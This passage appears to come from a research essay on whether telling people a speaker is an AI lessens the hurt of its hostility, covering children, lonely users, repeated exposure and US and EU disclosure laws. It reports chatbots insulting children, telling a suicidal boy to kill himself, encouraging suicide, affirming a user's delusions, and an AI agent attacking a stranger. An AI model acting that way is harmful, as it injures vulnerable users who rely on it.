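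Abrams and colleagues suggest that adults can distance themselves from exclusion by treating it as "just a game", and that children and teenagers find this harder. If they are right, the similar thought that "it's only a computer" might also comfort children less. Their evidence is that threatened needs predicted lower enjoyment among children and teenagers but not significantly among adults. However, the needs explained 23% of the variation in enjoyment among the youngest children and 15% among the adults, and with fewer than 50 people in each group, that gap is too small to show a real difference.

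Exclusion is also a poor test of whether the label protects children less than adults, because it barely seems to help adults. Jauch and colleagues found D to be about zero for exclusion, so the label could help children less only if being excluded by a computer hurt them more than being excluded by a person. Rudeness would be a better test, since adults may discount about a third of it when it comes from a chatbot, but insulting children for research is harder to justify than excluding them.

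### Whether children see more of a person in a machine

Children might be less protected because they don't fully understand what it means to be told that a speaker is a machine. The robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn says in BNN Bloomberg's *Letting your kids use AI chatbots?* (2025) that most adults can tell a real person from a chatbot simulating one, but that children, especially younger ones, may not fully understand the difference. Nomisha Kurian's study, described in the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*, combined real cases of risky conversations with evidence about child development. Kurian argues that chatbots handle the emotional side of conversation poorly and that children are likely to miss this.

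In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, until an experimenter put it in a closet despite its objections. Most of the children thought the robot was intelligent and had feelings, though the 15-year-olds were less likely to think so than the younger ones. Children who think a robot has feelings can also think it despises them, and telling them it is a robot wouldn't change this because they already know.

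Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested whether people give an obviously wrong answer to a visual question when everyone else in the group does. Adults gave in to other people but not to small humanoid robots, whereas children aged 7 to 9 did give in to the robots. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that adults discount machines more than children do. But it doesn't show that children yield to robots as readily as to other children. The children may have yielded because they assumed robots are good at such tasks, rather than because they cared what the robots thought of them.

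A small study suggests that teenagers can take rejection by a robot quite calmly. In *What if a Social Robot Excluded You?* (Mongile, Pusceddu and colleagues, 2023), 28 teenagers played a conversation game in pairs with the robot iCub. Whoever had the turn answered a personal question and chose who would go next. The robot at first alternated between the two teenagers, then chose only one of them. Afterwards, the teenagers it ignored rated it no differently from those it chose, and the group as a whole liked it slightly more than before. Adults judged the same robot harshly for excluding them in the later experiment by Cocchella and colleagues.

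The robot's behaviour may have been too mild to upset anyone. The other teenager often passed the turn to the ignored one, who still got 22% of the turns in the second half. Mongile and colleagues also thought that this half was too short. Everybody was meeting iCub for the first time, which may have been exciting enough to make up for being ignored. The published results cover what the teenagers thought of the robot, but not how much their needs were threatened.

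Among adults, younger people may treat machines less like people. In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings* (Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk, 2024), 244 people played Cyberball with another human and an AI agent. When the human refused to throw the ball to the agent, participants tended to compensate by throwing to it more often, as people do for an excluded human. Younger participants did this less. Participants also felt more sympathy for the excluded agent but did not think worse of the human who excluded it.

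This is weak evidence about age and hurt. The participants watched a machine being excluded but were not excluded themselves, and someone who feels no duty to include a machine can still be hurt when it ignores them. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion* gives their ages as 18 to 62, so "younger" means young adults, not children. Older participants were also more likely to perceive the treatment as unfair, but they might be more sensitive to unfairness towards anybody. The experiment can't rule this out because Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk relied on earlier research for their comparison with human victims.

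### The claim that chatbots are bullying children

In October 2025, Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, told reporters that "AI chatbots are now bullying kids". He said they were humiliating children, calling them losers and telling them to kill themselves. SBS's *AI 'supercharging' bullying, minister warns* reports that he had heard about the problem the day before, in a briefing from the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. He said he had also learned there that most bullying was happening through TikTok and Snapchat. He mentioned stories from overseas, but he gave no figures and named no chatbot in the remarks that SBS and *AI Chatbots Are Hurting Children, Warns Australian Education Minister* quote.

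The regulator's warning a month earlier, as described in Bloomberg's *AI Chatbots Are 'Clear Danger' to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025), was about chatbots that encourage suicide or have sexually explicit conversations, not ones that insult children. Within days of Clare's statement, The Conversation published a reply whose headline said there was "little evidence" of chatbots bullying children, though it added that this didn't make them safe. According to the summary in OECD's *Australia Orders AI Chatbot Firms to Address Child Safety After Harm Reports* (2025), the article treated the suicides linked to chatbots as tragic but isolated cases.

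One Australian case did fit Clare's description. For *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*, McLennan (2025) interviewed a youth counsellor about a lonely 13-year-old boy who switched between more than 50 browser tabs of AI companions. The counsellor said some of them told the boy he was ugly and disgusting and had no chance of making friends. The counsellor also said that when the boy was suicidal and turned to a chatbot for help, it told him to kill himself. The reporters could not verify the account because of client confidentiality.

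It is also unclear whether the boy knew he was talking to chatbots. He had told the counsellor that he had been talking to "some people online" and described having "50 people telling me different things", but he may have been speaking loosely. If he did know, the label did not protect him, but otherwise he may never have had its protection.

Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for the regulator in February and March 2026. Of those who had ever used an AI assistant or companion, 6% said one had bullied them or treated them hatefully. This included 4% who said it had been mean to them or called them names, and 3% who said it had been offensive or unfair about their identity. These experiences were similarly common across ages.

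Some children do report what Clare described, although he had little published evidence for it at the time. Bullying by people still appears to be far more common. About 5% of the children surveyed had ever had such an experience with an AI, while according to SBS, one in four Australian students in years four to nine reports being bullied every few weeks or more. The survey participants came from online panels, and their answers depend on what each child considers mean. Children might disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot that bluntly corrects someone's homework is being mean.

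Herbert and colleagues also found that 47% of the children who had used these tools said that one had made them feel something negative, and 14% had felt sad, upset or hurt. But the most common negative feeling was confusion, and the researchers did not ask whether hostility had caused the others. They also did not compare these reactions with reactions to similar treatment by people, so the survey provides no evidence about D.

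### Lonely and anxious people

The argument that knowing the speaker is a machine protects lonely people less usually has two steps. People who want company are more inclined to see a mind in a machine, and people who see a mind in it are hurt more by what it says. The evidence for the first step is fairly good.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Before they began, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. In the Replika group, those who wanted these things more later saw the chatbot as more humanlike, with a correlation of 0.40. In the word-game group, wanting company had almost no relation to how humanlike people found the games. Loneliness did not predict how humanlike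 people found Replika (a correlation of 0.03).

Epley and colleagues found in 2008 that people saw more mind in machines after being told they were likely to end up alone, according to Guingrich and Graziano. Bartz and colleagues found in 2016 that anxious attachment, a tendency to worry about whether others care about you, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. One explanation may be that people anthropomorphise when they are still looking for company, and some chronically lonely people have stopped looking.

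The second step is much weaker. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but mostly said it had helped. The study didn't examine hostile messages, so it can't show that an insult would have hurt these people more. Guingrich and Graziano also compared the 31 Replika users who were lonelier, more neurotic or otherwise more vulnerable with the other 47, and found no significant difference in how much Replika affected their relationships. With groups of this size, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

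Even if both steps are right, the combined effect may be modest. Suppose anthropomorphism correlated with hurt from a machine's insult at 0.5, which would be strong for this kind of research. Someone one standard deviation above average in wanting company would then be about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations more hurt through this route. An effect of that size would matter if millions of people use companion chatbots, but it wouldn't make the label useless for lonely people.

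It isn't clear that even exclusion by humans hurts anxiously attached people more than others. In *Avoidant attachment attenuates the need-threat for social exclusion*, Izaki, Wang and Kawamoto (2022) had 133 Japanese students play Cyberball with what they believed were two other students. Those high in anxious attachment reported a weaker sense of belonging and meaningful existence than those low in it, whether they were excluded or included. The gap among excluded students therefore doesn't show that exclusion hurt the anxious ones more. But with about 17 people in each combination of game and attachment, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and Izaki and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more distress among anxious people.

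Students high in avoidant attachment, who prefer not to depend on others, lost less self-esteem when the other players in a ball game excluded them. But they were less comfortable than other students when they got the ball half the time. If this carries over to machines, a companion chatbot that keeps seeking contact might bother such people more than one that ignores them.

People who are sensitive to rejection anxiously expect it and react strongly to it. There is a good argument that the label should help them more than others. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people worry less about an AI's bad opinion than about a person's, so those who worry most about being judged have the most to gain. This may be one reason they confide in chatbots. But a person who has retreated to a chatbot because people reject them may have nowhere else to go when it becomes hostile. Researchers could test this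 by measuring rejection sensitivity in an experiment like Ludlage's, with enough participants to compare D between people with high and low sensitivity.

Lonely people may also encounter more of this hostility because they talk to chatbots more about their problems. Herbert and colleagues cite an American study of AI users aged 9 to 17 by O'Neil and colleagues (2026). In that study, lonely children and those who found it hard to make friends were especially likely to talk to AI about their feelings or problems. More exposure would increase the total harm they suffer without making the label less effective.

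### Depression and psychosis

There is even less evidence about people with depression or psychosis. The experiments that varied the label mostly recruited students or members of the general public, so they don't show whether D is different for people with either condition.

Some indirect evidence suggests that mental illness affects how people see chatbots. In one of Guingrich and Graziano's statistical models, people with more mental health problems and lower self-esteem saw Replika as more humanlike. But this model used 20 characteristics to explain the ratings of 78 people, which makes chance findings likely. Neither result held in a more cautious model, though people who wanted company more still saw Replika as more humanlike.

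In the Australian survey, children with a disability (including mental health conditions and neurodivergence) were more likely than others to say that AI had made them feel something negative (54% against 45%), but no more likely to report harmful interactions with it. They may therefore react more strongly to the same treatment, though they were also more likely to say that AI had made them feel liked, valued or accepted (51% against 44%). Children with a diagnosed mental health condition were about twice as likely as those without a disability to have asked AI for mental health advice (39% against 18%), so they have more occasions when a cruel reply could harm them.

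A label saying that the speaker is a machine probably helps people with depression or paranoid delusions less than it helps others. Depressed people often already believe they are worthless or a burden. If a chatbot tells them so, knowing it has no contempt for them removes only part of the hurt, because they may think it is right. Somebody with paranoid delusions may not believe the label at all. Some Replika reviewers concluded that real people were typing its messages, and a person who already thinks others are watching them could reach that conclusion more easily. These are only predictions, but they call for different remedies, because repeating the label won't help someone who believes it but agrees with the insult.

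McLennan reports the case of a 26-year-old woman in the early stages of psychosis who said that ChatGPT agreed with her delusions. She became convinced that her friends were "preying on my downfall", her mental health got worse, and she went into hospital. She did not think ChatGPT had caused her psychosis, but said it had "enabled" some of her more harmful delusions. The case did not involve hostility towards the user.

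### What the lawsuits allege

The gravest lawsuits over chatbots also mainly allege encouragement and emotional dependence rather than hostility. SBS describes an American lawsuit from October 2024 alleging that a chatbot pushed a teenager to take his own life. In September 2025, American parents told a Senate hearing that chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves. These are allegations, and a suicide usually has several causes. But if they are true, the worst harm can come from a chatbot that seems to be on the user's side. McLennan quotes the researcher Raffaele Ciriello on a Belgian father who killed himself after a chatbot told him that they would be united in heaven, a message more loving than hostile.

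D covers only harm from hostility, so it doesn't apply to this kind of harm. A label might still help, for example by making someone less willing to trust a chatbot's advice about whether life is worth living. But a teenager who isn't hurt by a chatbot's insults because "it's only a machine" could still come to depend on one that is always kind.

A chatbot's reply can be both a taunt and an encouragement. According to the counsellor, when the 13-year-old boy said he was suicidal, the chatbot answered with something like "Oh yeah, well do it then". Knowing that no person despised him might have made the taunt hurt less, but it would not have given him the help he was asking for.

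## What repeated exposure does

Most experiments on hostility from machines last a few minutes, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may meet the same kind of insult many times. Repetition could make it more useful to know that the speaker is a machine. Ten pointless insults from a chatbot are good evidence that its insults mean nothing, whereas ten from a colleague suggest real dislike. But repetition could also make this knowledge less useful. Constant hostility may leave people too tired to remind themselves that the chatbot is only a program. They may also grow attached to it between insults and care more about what it says.

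With repetition, a reaction can weaken (habituation) or strengthen (sensitisation). Knowing which happens with machines isn't enough to work out how D changes, because reactions to people can change too. The following figures for the distress that hostility adds are invented.

| | From a person | From a machine | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Later, if people learn to ignore the machine | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
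| Later, if people grow attached to the machine | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Later, if people get used to both | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Later, if the person's hostility starts to look deliberate | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |

In the last row, aggression from the machine hurts as much as it did in the first week. D has doubled only because aggression from the person hurts more than it did then.

### Three games of catch

In *It will (never) stop hurting*, Büttner, Jauch and colleagues (2024) had 194 people in the UK play Cyberball three times, with three days between games. The program either included participants in both of the first two games or excluded them from both, then randomly included or excluded them in the third. All participants were told that the other players were pre-programmed, so the study tested repeated exclusion by machines, although its aim was to learn about exclusion in general. After each game,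 participants rated how threatened they felt their needs were on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Need threat in the third game | After two inclusions | After two exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Included | 3.56 | 2.38 |
| Excluded | 7.96 | 8.10 |

People excluded for the third time were hurt about as much as people excluded from the game for the first time. The data favoured no difference between these groups by about four to one. Among people the program excluded three times, need threat hardly changed from game to game, and the data favoured no change by twelve to one. Judging from the published averages, two earlier exclusions probably reduced the hurt of the third by no more than about a tenth.

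This is fairly strong evidence against habituation, at least over a week. People had known from the start that the players were programs, and nothing in the game suggested otherwise, so it should have been easy for them to learn that a program's behaviour is not a judgement of them. Yet their comments showed that they imagined the players as the same persons from one game to the next.

This result is weaker evidence against sensitisation because an average of 8.10 out of 9 leaves little room for the hurt to grow, as Büttner and colleagues acknowledge.

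More surprisingly, people enjoyed inclusion more if the program had previously excluded them. This makes D harder to track. Exclusion added 4.4 points for people with a history of inclusion and 5.7 for people with a history of exclusion, but almost all of the difference between those figures came from the included players feeling better, rather than from sensitisation. If the same thing happens in conversation, a chatbot that is kind again after a cruel spell could please its user more than one that was kind all along, and the user might keep talking to it and experience more cruelty as well as more kindness.

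This experiment can't show whether D changed, because none of the participants thought they were playing with people. Büttner and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which being excluded twice in a row hurt no more than being excluded once. In one of them, by Tang and Richardson (2013), this was true even when people did the first excluding and a computer did the second. If reactions to humans and machines both stay level, D for exclusion should stay near zero, as it was in single games.

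Repeated insults might affect people differently from repeated exclusion. Being left out of a game is much the same every time, but when a program repeats an insult word for word, the user can tell it is a program. A language model can word each insult differently and fit it to what the user has just confided, so its insults may not sound any more mechanical with repetition.

### Giving up

Three games in a week are a poor test of what years of being ignored do to people. In their second study, Büttner and colleagues asked 183 people how often others ignored or excluded them in daily life, then had them play Cyberball once. Exclusion from the game added about as much distress for people who felt chronically excluded as for everyone else. But the chronically excluded were more distressed a few minutes later whether the game had included or excluded them, so being included in one game did little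 to help them. Most participants reported fairly little exclusion in daily life, averaging 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the study is less informative about people whom almost everybody shuns.

Carter-Sowell's dissertation on chronic ostracism, *Salting a wound, building a callous, or throwing in the towel?*, allows that people may grow more sensitive, grow tougher, or give up. Williams calls giving up the resignation stage. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Ostracism hurts—but how?*, he says that coping "requires psychological resources", which run out if the ostracism lasts too long. Psychologists first learned about resignation from interviews and have only recently begun to test it in other ways.

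Riva and colleagues (2017) compared 82 people who had experienced long-term exclusion with healthy people and with patients who had chronic pain, high blood pressure or kidney disease. The excluded group reported more alienation, helplessness, depression and feelings of unworthiness than any other group. A second study found no sign that a brief exclusion has these effects, so this resignation doesn't seem to be just a stronger version of the reaction to being excluded in a game of Cyberball.

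Depressed people may also notice exclusion more, or withdraw and so receive fewer invitations. Marinucci and Riva (2021), in *Surrendering to social emptiness*, addressed this by surveying 112 asylum seekers three times over six months. Feeling excluded at the start, or after three months, predicted greater resignation at the end. This order of events fits Williams's theory, though asylum seekers have many other reasons to lose hope.

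Resignation may also be avoidable. Aureli, Marinucci and Riva (2020) found the most resignation among prisoners who had no support group, while 31 prisoners who attended one were no more resigned than people outside prison. If prisoners chose whether to attend, those who did may already have been coping better.

All of this research is about exclusion by people and institutions. A chatbot that ignored somebody for months would probably not have the same effect by itself, because most users have other company and can delete the app. The risk is greater for someone who has little other company. Knowing that the chatbot is a machine is unlikely to help that person much, because in Williams's theory people give up when their needs go unmet for too long, and that knowledge meets none of those needs.

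### Weeks with a friendly chatbot

If attachment and perceived mind make a machine's hostility hurt more, then how quickly they develop matters. Researchers have tracked both over several weeks, but only with friendly or emotionally cool chatbots. These trials can show whether attachment and perceived mind grow with exposure, but not whether hostility then does more harm.

The largest study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from very warm to cold and formal. The warmth was set by a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, so users could not easily change it through what they typed. Participants chatted with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four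 weeks.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

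The increase in sadness fits the prediction that attachment makes people more vulnerable over time, but it was modest and came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They may have been reacting more to the coming loss than to the previous weeks of contact. Participants' view of the chatbot as a friend or a tool depended strongly on its warmth, but that view had settled by the end of the first week. If a chatbot's insults hurt because people see it as a friend, most of the added risk may develop within days.

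Beliefs about machines in general took longer to change. After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions scored about five points higher than users of the cold versions on the belief that AI is really conscious. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, its warmth made no significant difference to this belief a month later. Most people in both groups still doubted that AI is conscious, so a user who knows that the speaker is a machine will usually still think that it feels no contempt, though this knowledge may become slightly less reassuring.

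Guingrich and Graziano also found little sign that the tendency to see a person in a chatbot wears off. People who wanted company more at the start of their three-week trial tended to find Replika more humanlike after one week (a correlation of 0.34), two weeks (0.45) and three (0.38). However, four weeks after the trial, only 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had used Replika again, compared with 62% who had gone back to the word games. People paid to use a companion chatbot may never become as attached as those who seek one out, so both trials could underestimate the effects on ordinary users.

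The cold versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial come closest to an unfriendly machine. People grew to like them, which suggests that a cool manner becomes easier to accept with time, but these versions were formal rather than rude, and people found them about as helpful as the warm ones. Some participants also had not fully got used to the coldness. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions.

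The odds of saying goodbye at all were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. This counts against the idea that people are polite to machines only while the machines are new to them, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to either condition.

### When people pass it on

Repeated bad treatment can also make people treat others worse. In Purdue University's *Professor: Pain of ostracism can be deep, long-lasting*, Williams describes people in the resignation stage as less helpful and more aggressive to others in general. A milder form of this effect can appear within minutes, even when the bad treatment comes from a machine.

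*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports two experiments with 4,171 American adults in total. They played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can earn more by betraying the other. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person, but a program made the partner's choices in both cases. It either always cooperated, always betrayed the participant, copied the participant's last move or chose at random. Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner who was a real person.

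People whose first partner had always betrayed them started the new game normally, but by the third or fourth round they cooperated less than people whose first partner had chosen at random. This effect did not differ significantly between partners labelled bots and partners labelled humans in either experiment. The researchers conclude that the effects were similar in size, but they report no equivalence test or Bayes factor for the comparison, so the effect could still be moderately smaller for partners labelled bots.

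The label did make a difference during the first game. By the seventh round of the first experiment, people were cooperating more with a bot that always betrayed them than with a "person" who did the same. They may have been more forgiving towards the bot, or hoping to trick it into cooperating. Although they retaliated less against the bot, its behaviour still left the next person they met worse off. A study that measured only how people respond to a hostile machine would miss this effect.

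The bot label also reduced later cooperation, whatever the partner had done. In the second experiment, it lowered the odds of cooperating with the new person by 26%. People felt less empathy for a partner they expected to be a bot, which explained part of the drop. Labelling a machine honestly could therefore slightly harm other people, even if it protects the user.

Betrayal in this game means choosing purple instead of orange, and the session lasted about ten minutes. The results therefore give little support to the claim that a year with an abusive chatbot would make someone abusive.

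### The missing study

To find out how repetition changes D, researchers would have to expose people to hostile or neutral messages for several weeks, label the sender as a human or a machine, and measure distress after each session. At the end, they could switch some people to the opposite treatment, as Büttner and colleagues did, to separate the effect of a new insult from the effect of a long history of insults.

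Such a study could be done with a manageable number of people. Suppose rudeness from a chatbot hurts 36% less than rudeness from a person in the first week, the figure found in Leiden, and 72% less in the fourth. For an 80% chance of detecting that change, about 320 people would have to finish the study, assuming their scores in the two weeks correlate at 0.5. If the reduction in hurt grew only to 54%, about 1,300 people would have to finish. Kirk and colleagues kept more than 1,800 people in a study for four weeks.

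Long studies are difficult to run mainly for ethical reasons. A study long enough to show whether people become resigned might make some of them resigned. Telling participants that the other players are human also requires either real people who are cruel for weeks or a lie that lasts as long. Büttner and colleagues told participants that the players were programs partly to avoid deceiving them for several days. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the researchers could admit the deception within minutes.

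A long deception would also damage the results. In Leiden, almost a quarter of the "human" group voiced doubts after four minutes, and more people would presumably become suspicious over a month. Since disbelief pulls D towards zero, the discount would seem to shrink even if it hadn't. People must also be free to leave, and those hurt most by the insults would probably leave first, so the remaining group would seem to have got used to them. Researchers could reduce this problem by continuing to survey people who had stopped chatting.

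The safeguards Kirk and colleagues used would be a reasonable minimum for a hostile version. The researchers monitored participants' welfare, gave them a button that ended the conversation and reported harm, and explained the research at the end. With their chatbots, participants pressed the button only for technical faults. Researchers could also warn participants how they might be treated. Jauch and colleagues found that expecting exclusion makes little difference to how much it hurts, so a warning might not spoil a study of exclusion, though it could make an insult hurt much less.

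The safest experiment would repeat Büttner and colleagues' three games with a group who play against real people. Those people could follow a script, and the researchers could tell participants this. In Zadro and colleagues' small experiment, scripted exclusion hurt about as much as unscripted exclusion, so this design might avoid deception without removing the effect. It would still test only mild exclusion over a week.

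To learn about worse treatment over longer periods, researchers will have to study hostility they didn't cause. *Ostracism in Everyday Life* shows how a diary study could work. In one of its two studies, 323 people recorded each time somebody ostracised them over 14 days, for 1,107 reports in total. In the other, 272 people answered questions at set times for a week and reported 767 such experiences. A similar diary could ask whether a person or a machine was responsible, how much the treatment hurt, and how the target felt the next day.

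Hostility from machines is much rarer than ostracism by people, so researchers would need to recruit heavy users of companion chatbots and follow them for months. People and chatbots also say different things, so researchers would need to compare reactions to equally nasty messages. Independent raters who don't know the source could use saved chats and text messages to score how nasty each message was.

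Chatbot companies already have records of many users over long periods. With users' consent, researchers could compare how a person responds to a first hostile message and to a fifth, such as whether they object, log off or come back the next day. A software update that made a chatbot colder for everyone at once would be especially useful, because it would reach some users in their first week and others after a year. But long-standing users chose to stay, so they may differ from newcomers in other ways. Coming back the next day could also mean either that the message didn't hurt or that the user had nobody else to talk to.

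## What follows for rules that require disclosure

Lawmakers have written disclosure rules without waiting for long studies of hostile chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve American states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI system. The European Union has a similar rule for AI systems in general. Few of these laws do much about insults once the user has seen the notice.

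### What the laws require

| Law | Whom the notice must reach, and when | Status in December 2026 | Limits on hostile conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system, by the first interaction, unless it is obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 | None |
| California SB 1001 | People whom a bot would otherwise deceive to sell something or sway a vote | In force since 2019 | None |
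| California SB 243 | Users who would otherwise be misled; known minors in every case, with reminders at least every three hours | In force since 1 January 2026 | Suicide and self-harm content; sexual content for known minors |
| New York's companion law | All users, at the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours | In force since November 2025 | None |
| New York's law for minors | No notice, but the chatbot may not suggest to minors that it is human | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Sexual content, promotion of self-harm, and "personal opinions" |
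| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Children, periodically during long conversations | Most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Indirect, through a duty to reduce severe emotional harm |

The EU AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system started on time, although many people thought that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the whole Act in 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the package to 24 July. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains that Article 50 got only one extension. Generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output so that software can recognise it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the European Commission adopted guidelines on the duty to tell people on 20 July.

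Other parts of EU law do restrict conduct. The Omnibus bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of people, from December 2026. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulation that distorts people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it doesn't cover an insult that hurts someone without changing their decisions.

Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act generally exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it might not cover a hobbyist whose agent attacks a stranger. Even if the disclosure rule had applied to the attack on Scott Shambaugh, it would have changed little, because the agent had openly presented itself as an AI.

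SB 1001 is the narrowest of these laws. According to a California Legislature analysis, it bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only if the aim is to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law doesn't cover a bot that poses as a person merely to humiliate someone. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have broadened the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

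The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to carry a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were human. The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as sustain a relationship over several conversations, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. If it had applied when Gemini told Vidhay Reddy to die, a notice would have told him nothing new. The law also requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and "Please die" arguably counts as such content. Calling him a burden on society without mentioning death would probably have been lawful.

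Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Under the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes, companies must tell children that the chatbot is an AI, repeat the notice "periodically" during long conversations, and not let the chatbot claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. By default, the law also limits children to an hour per session and two hours a day, which would make a reminder every three hours pointless. The old rules for minors seem to end on 1 January 2027, six months before companies have to give the new notice. During that gap, children in California would get only the general notice for users who might be misled.

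New York has taken a similar path. Its older law, the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), requires a notice that "the user is not communicating with a human", and applies to adults as well as children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors on 28 October 2026. The new law prohibits companies from offering minors twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour and lets the state attorney general sue violators.

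Both new laws for minors restrict flattery, but neither mentions insults. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not present minors with its "personal opinions", so "I think you're a loser" looks unlawful, but it is less clear whether "You're a loser" is. In California, a company must assess and reduce the risk of severe emotional harm "to a reasonable child", which could include harm from repeated abuse. But messages that would not upset most children much may badly hurt a depressed 13-year-old, and it isn't obvious that the company has to plan for that child.

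The focus on flattery makes sense given the cases that prompted these laws, which mainly concern dependence and encouragement to commit suicide. Some rules aimed at dependence could still make hostility less harmful. Adam's Law turns off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, and the New York law stops chatbots from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours ago. With these limits in place, a chatbot can't insult a child using something the child confided a month earlier. If attachment matters as much as the third view predicts, these limits may protect children from cruelty better than a notice does, though nobody has tested this.

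For adults, most new rules are still about disclosure. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) records a California law on customer-service chatbots, signed in September 2026. According to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026), from 1 January 2027 companies with yearly revenue above $500 million will have to tell customers when they are using an AI chatbot and make it easy to reach a person instead.

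### Deception and hurt

Disclosure rules are mainly meant to prevent deception. SB 1001 targets people who use bots to trick buyers and voters, the EU AI Act's preamble mentions impersonation and deception, and SB 243 requires its general notice if a user would be misled. A notice suits this purpose well because it corrects a false belief when the person reads and believes it. For example, it could correct the belief that harms someone who sends money to an online lover they think is human.

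A chatbot's insults can hurt people who know it is a chatbot. Most of the reviewers who complained about Replika had known this all along. We can judge whether a disclosure notice prevents deception by checking whether people know what they are talking to, but to judge whether it protects them from hostility, we also need to know D, the share of the hurt that this knowledge removes.

Even a large D isn't enough for a notice to help much. It can only help people who would otherwise have thought that a person was speaking, and only if they notice and believe it. Take the hurt that a set of hostile messages would cause if everybody thought a person had written them. The share of it that a notice removes is:

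Reduction = share who would otherwise think it was a person × share of those who notice and believe the label × D

On a companion app, the first number is close to zero, so the notice removes almost none of the hurt. A notice could do more on social media. In the experiment by Pei and colleagues, 77% of participants attributed an AI-written abusive message to a human. Only 27% of the people who saw the pay gap bot's comment later recalled that it came from a bot, and Ludlage's best estimate of D for rudeness was 0.36. Multiplying these three numbers gives a reduction in hurt of about 7%. If everybody noticed the label, the reduction would be about 28%.

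These figures come from three quite different experiments, so 7% is only a rough illustration. The target of an insult probably also reads it more carefully than a bystander reads a comment about a company. Still, more noticeable labels could help targets on social media a lot, though they would do almost nothing on companion apps.

An early version of SB 243, California's companion chatbot bill, was also meant to reduce emotional manipulation, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. It would have required reasonable steps against manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, and reminders every three hours for all users. The final law has no such limit on manipulation, and for adults it mostly covers notices and suicide protocols. A later California Legislature analysis reports that amendments also removed the reminders for users not known to be minors, and that the changes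 led some supporters to withdraw their backing.

### What labels change

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), the best-known test of whether AI labels protect people from persuasion, found no sign that they do. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments shifted people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

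People had noticed and believed the labels, so this result is harder to dismiss than the one for the pay gap bot. However, the label described the AI as an expert, which may have added credibility and hidden any loss of trust from its being a machine. An argument can also persuade people whoever makes it, while much of an insult's force may come from the speaker's contempt. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what readers of a public attack believe than about how its target feels. Readers may accept a plausible case against someone even when it is labeled as written by an AI.

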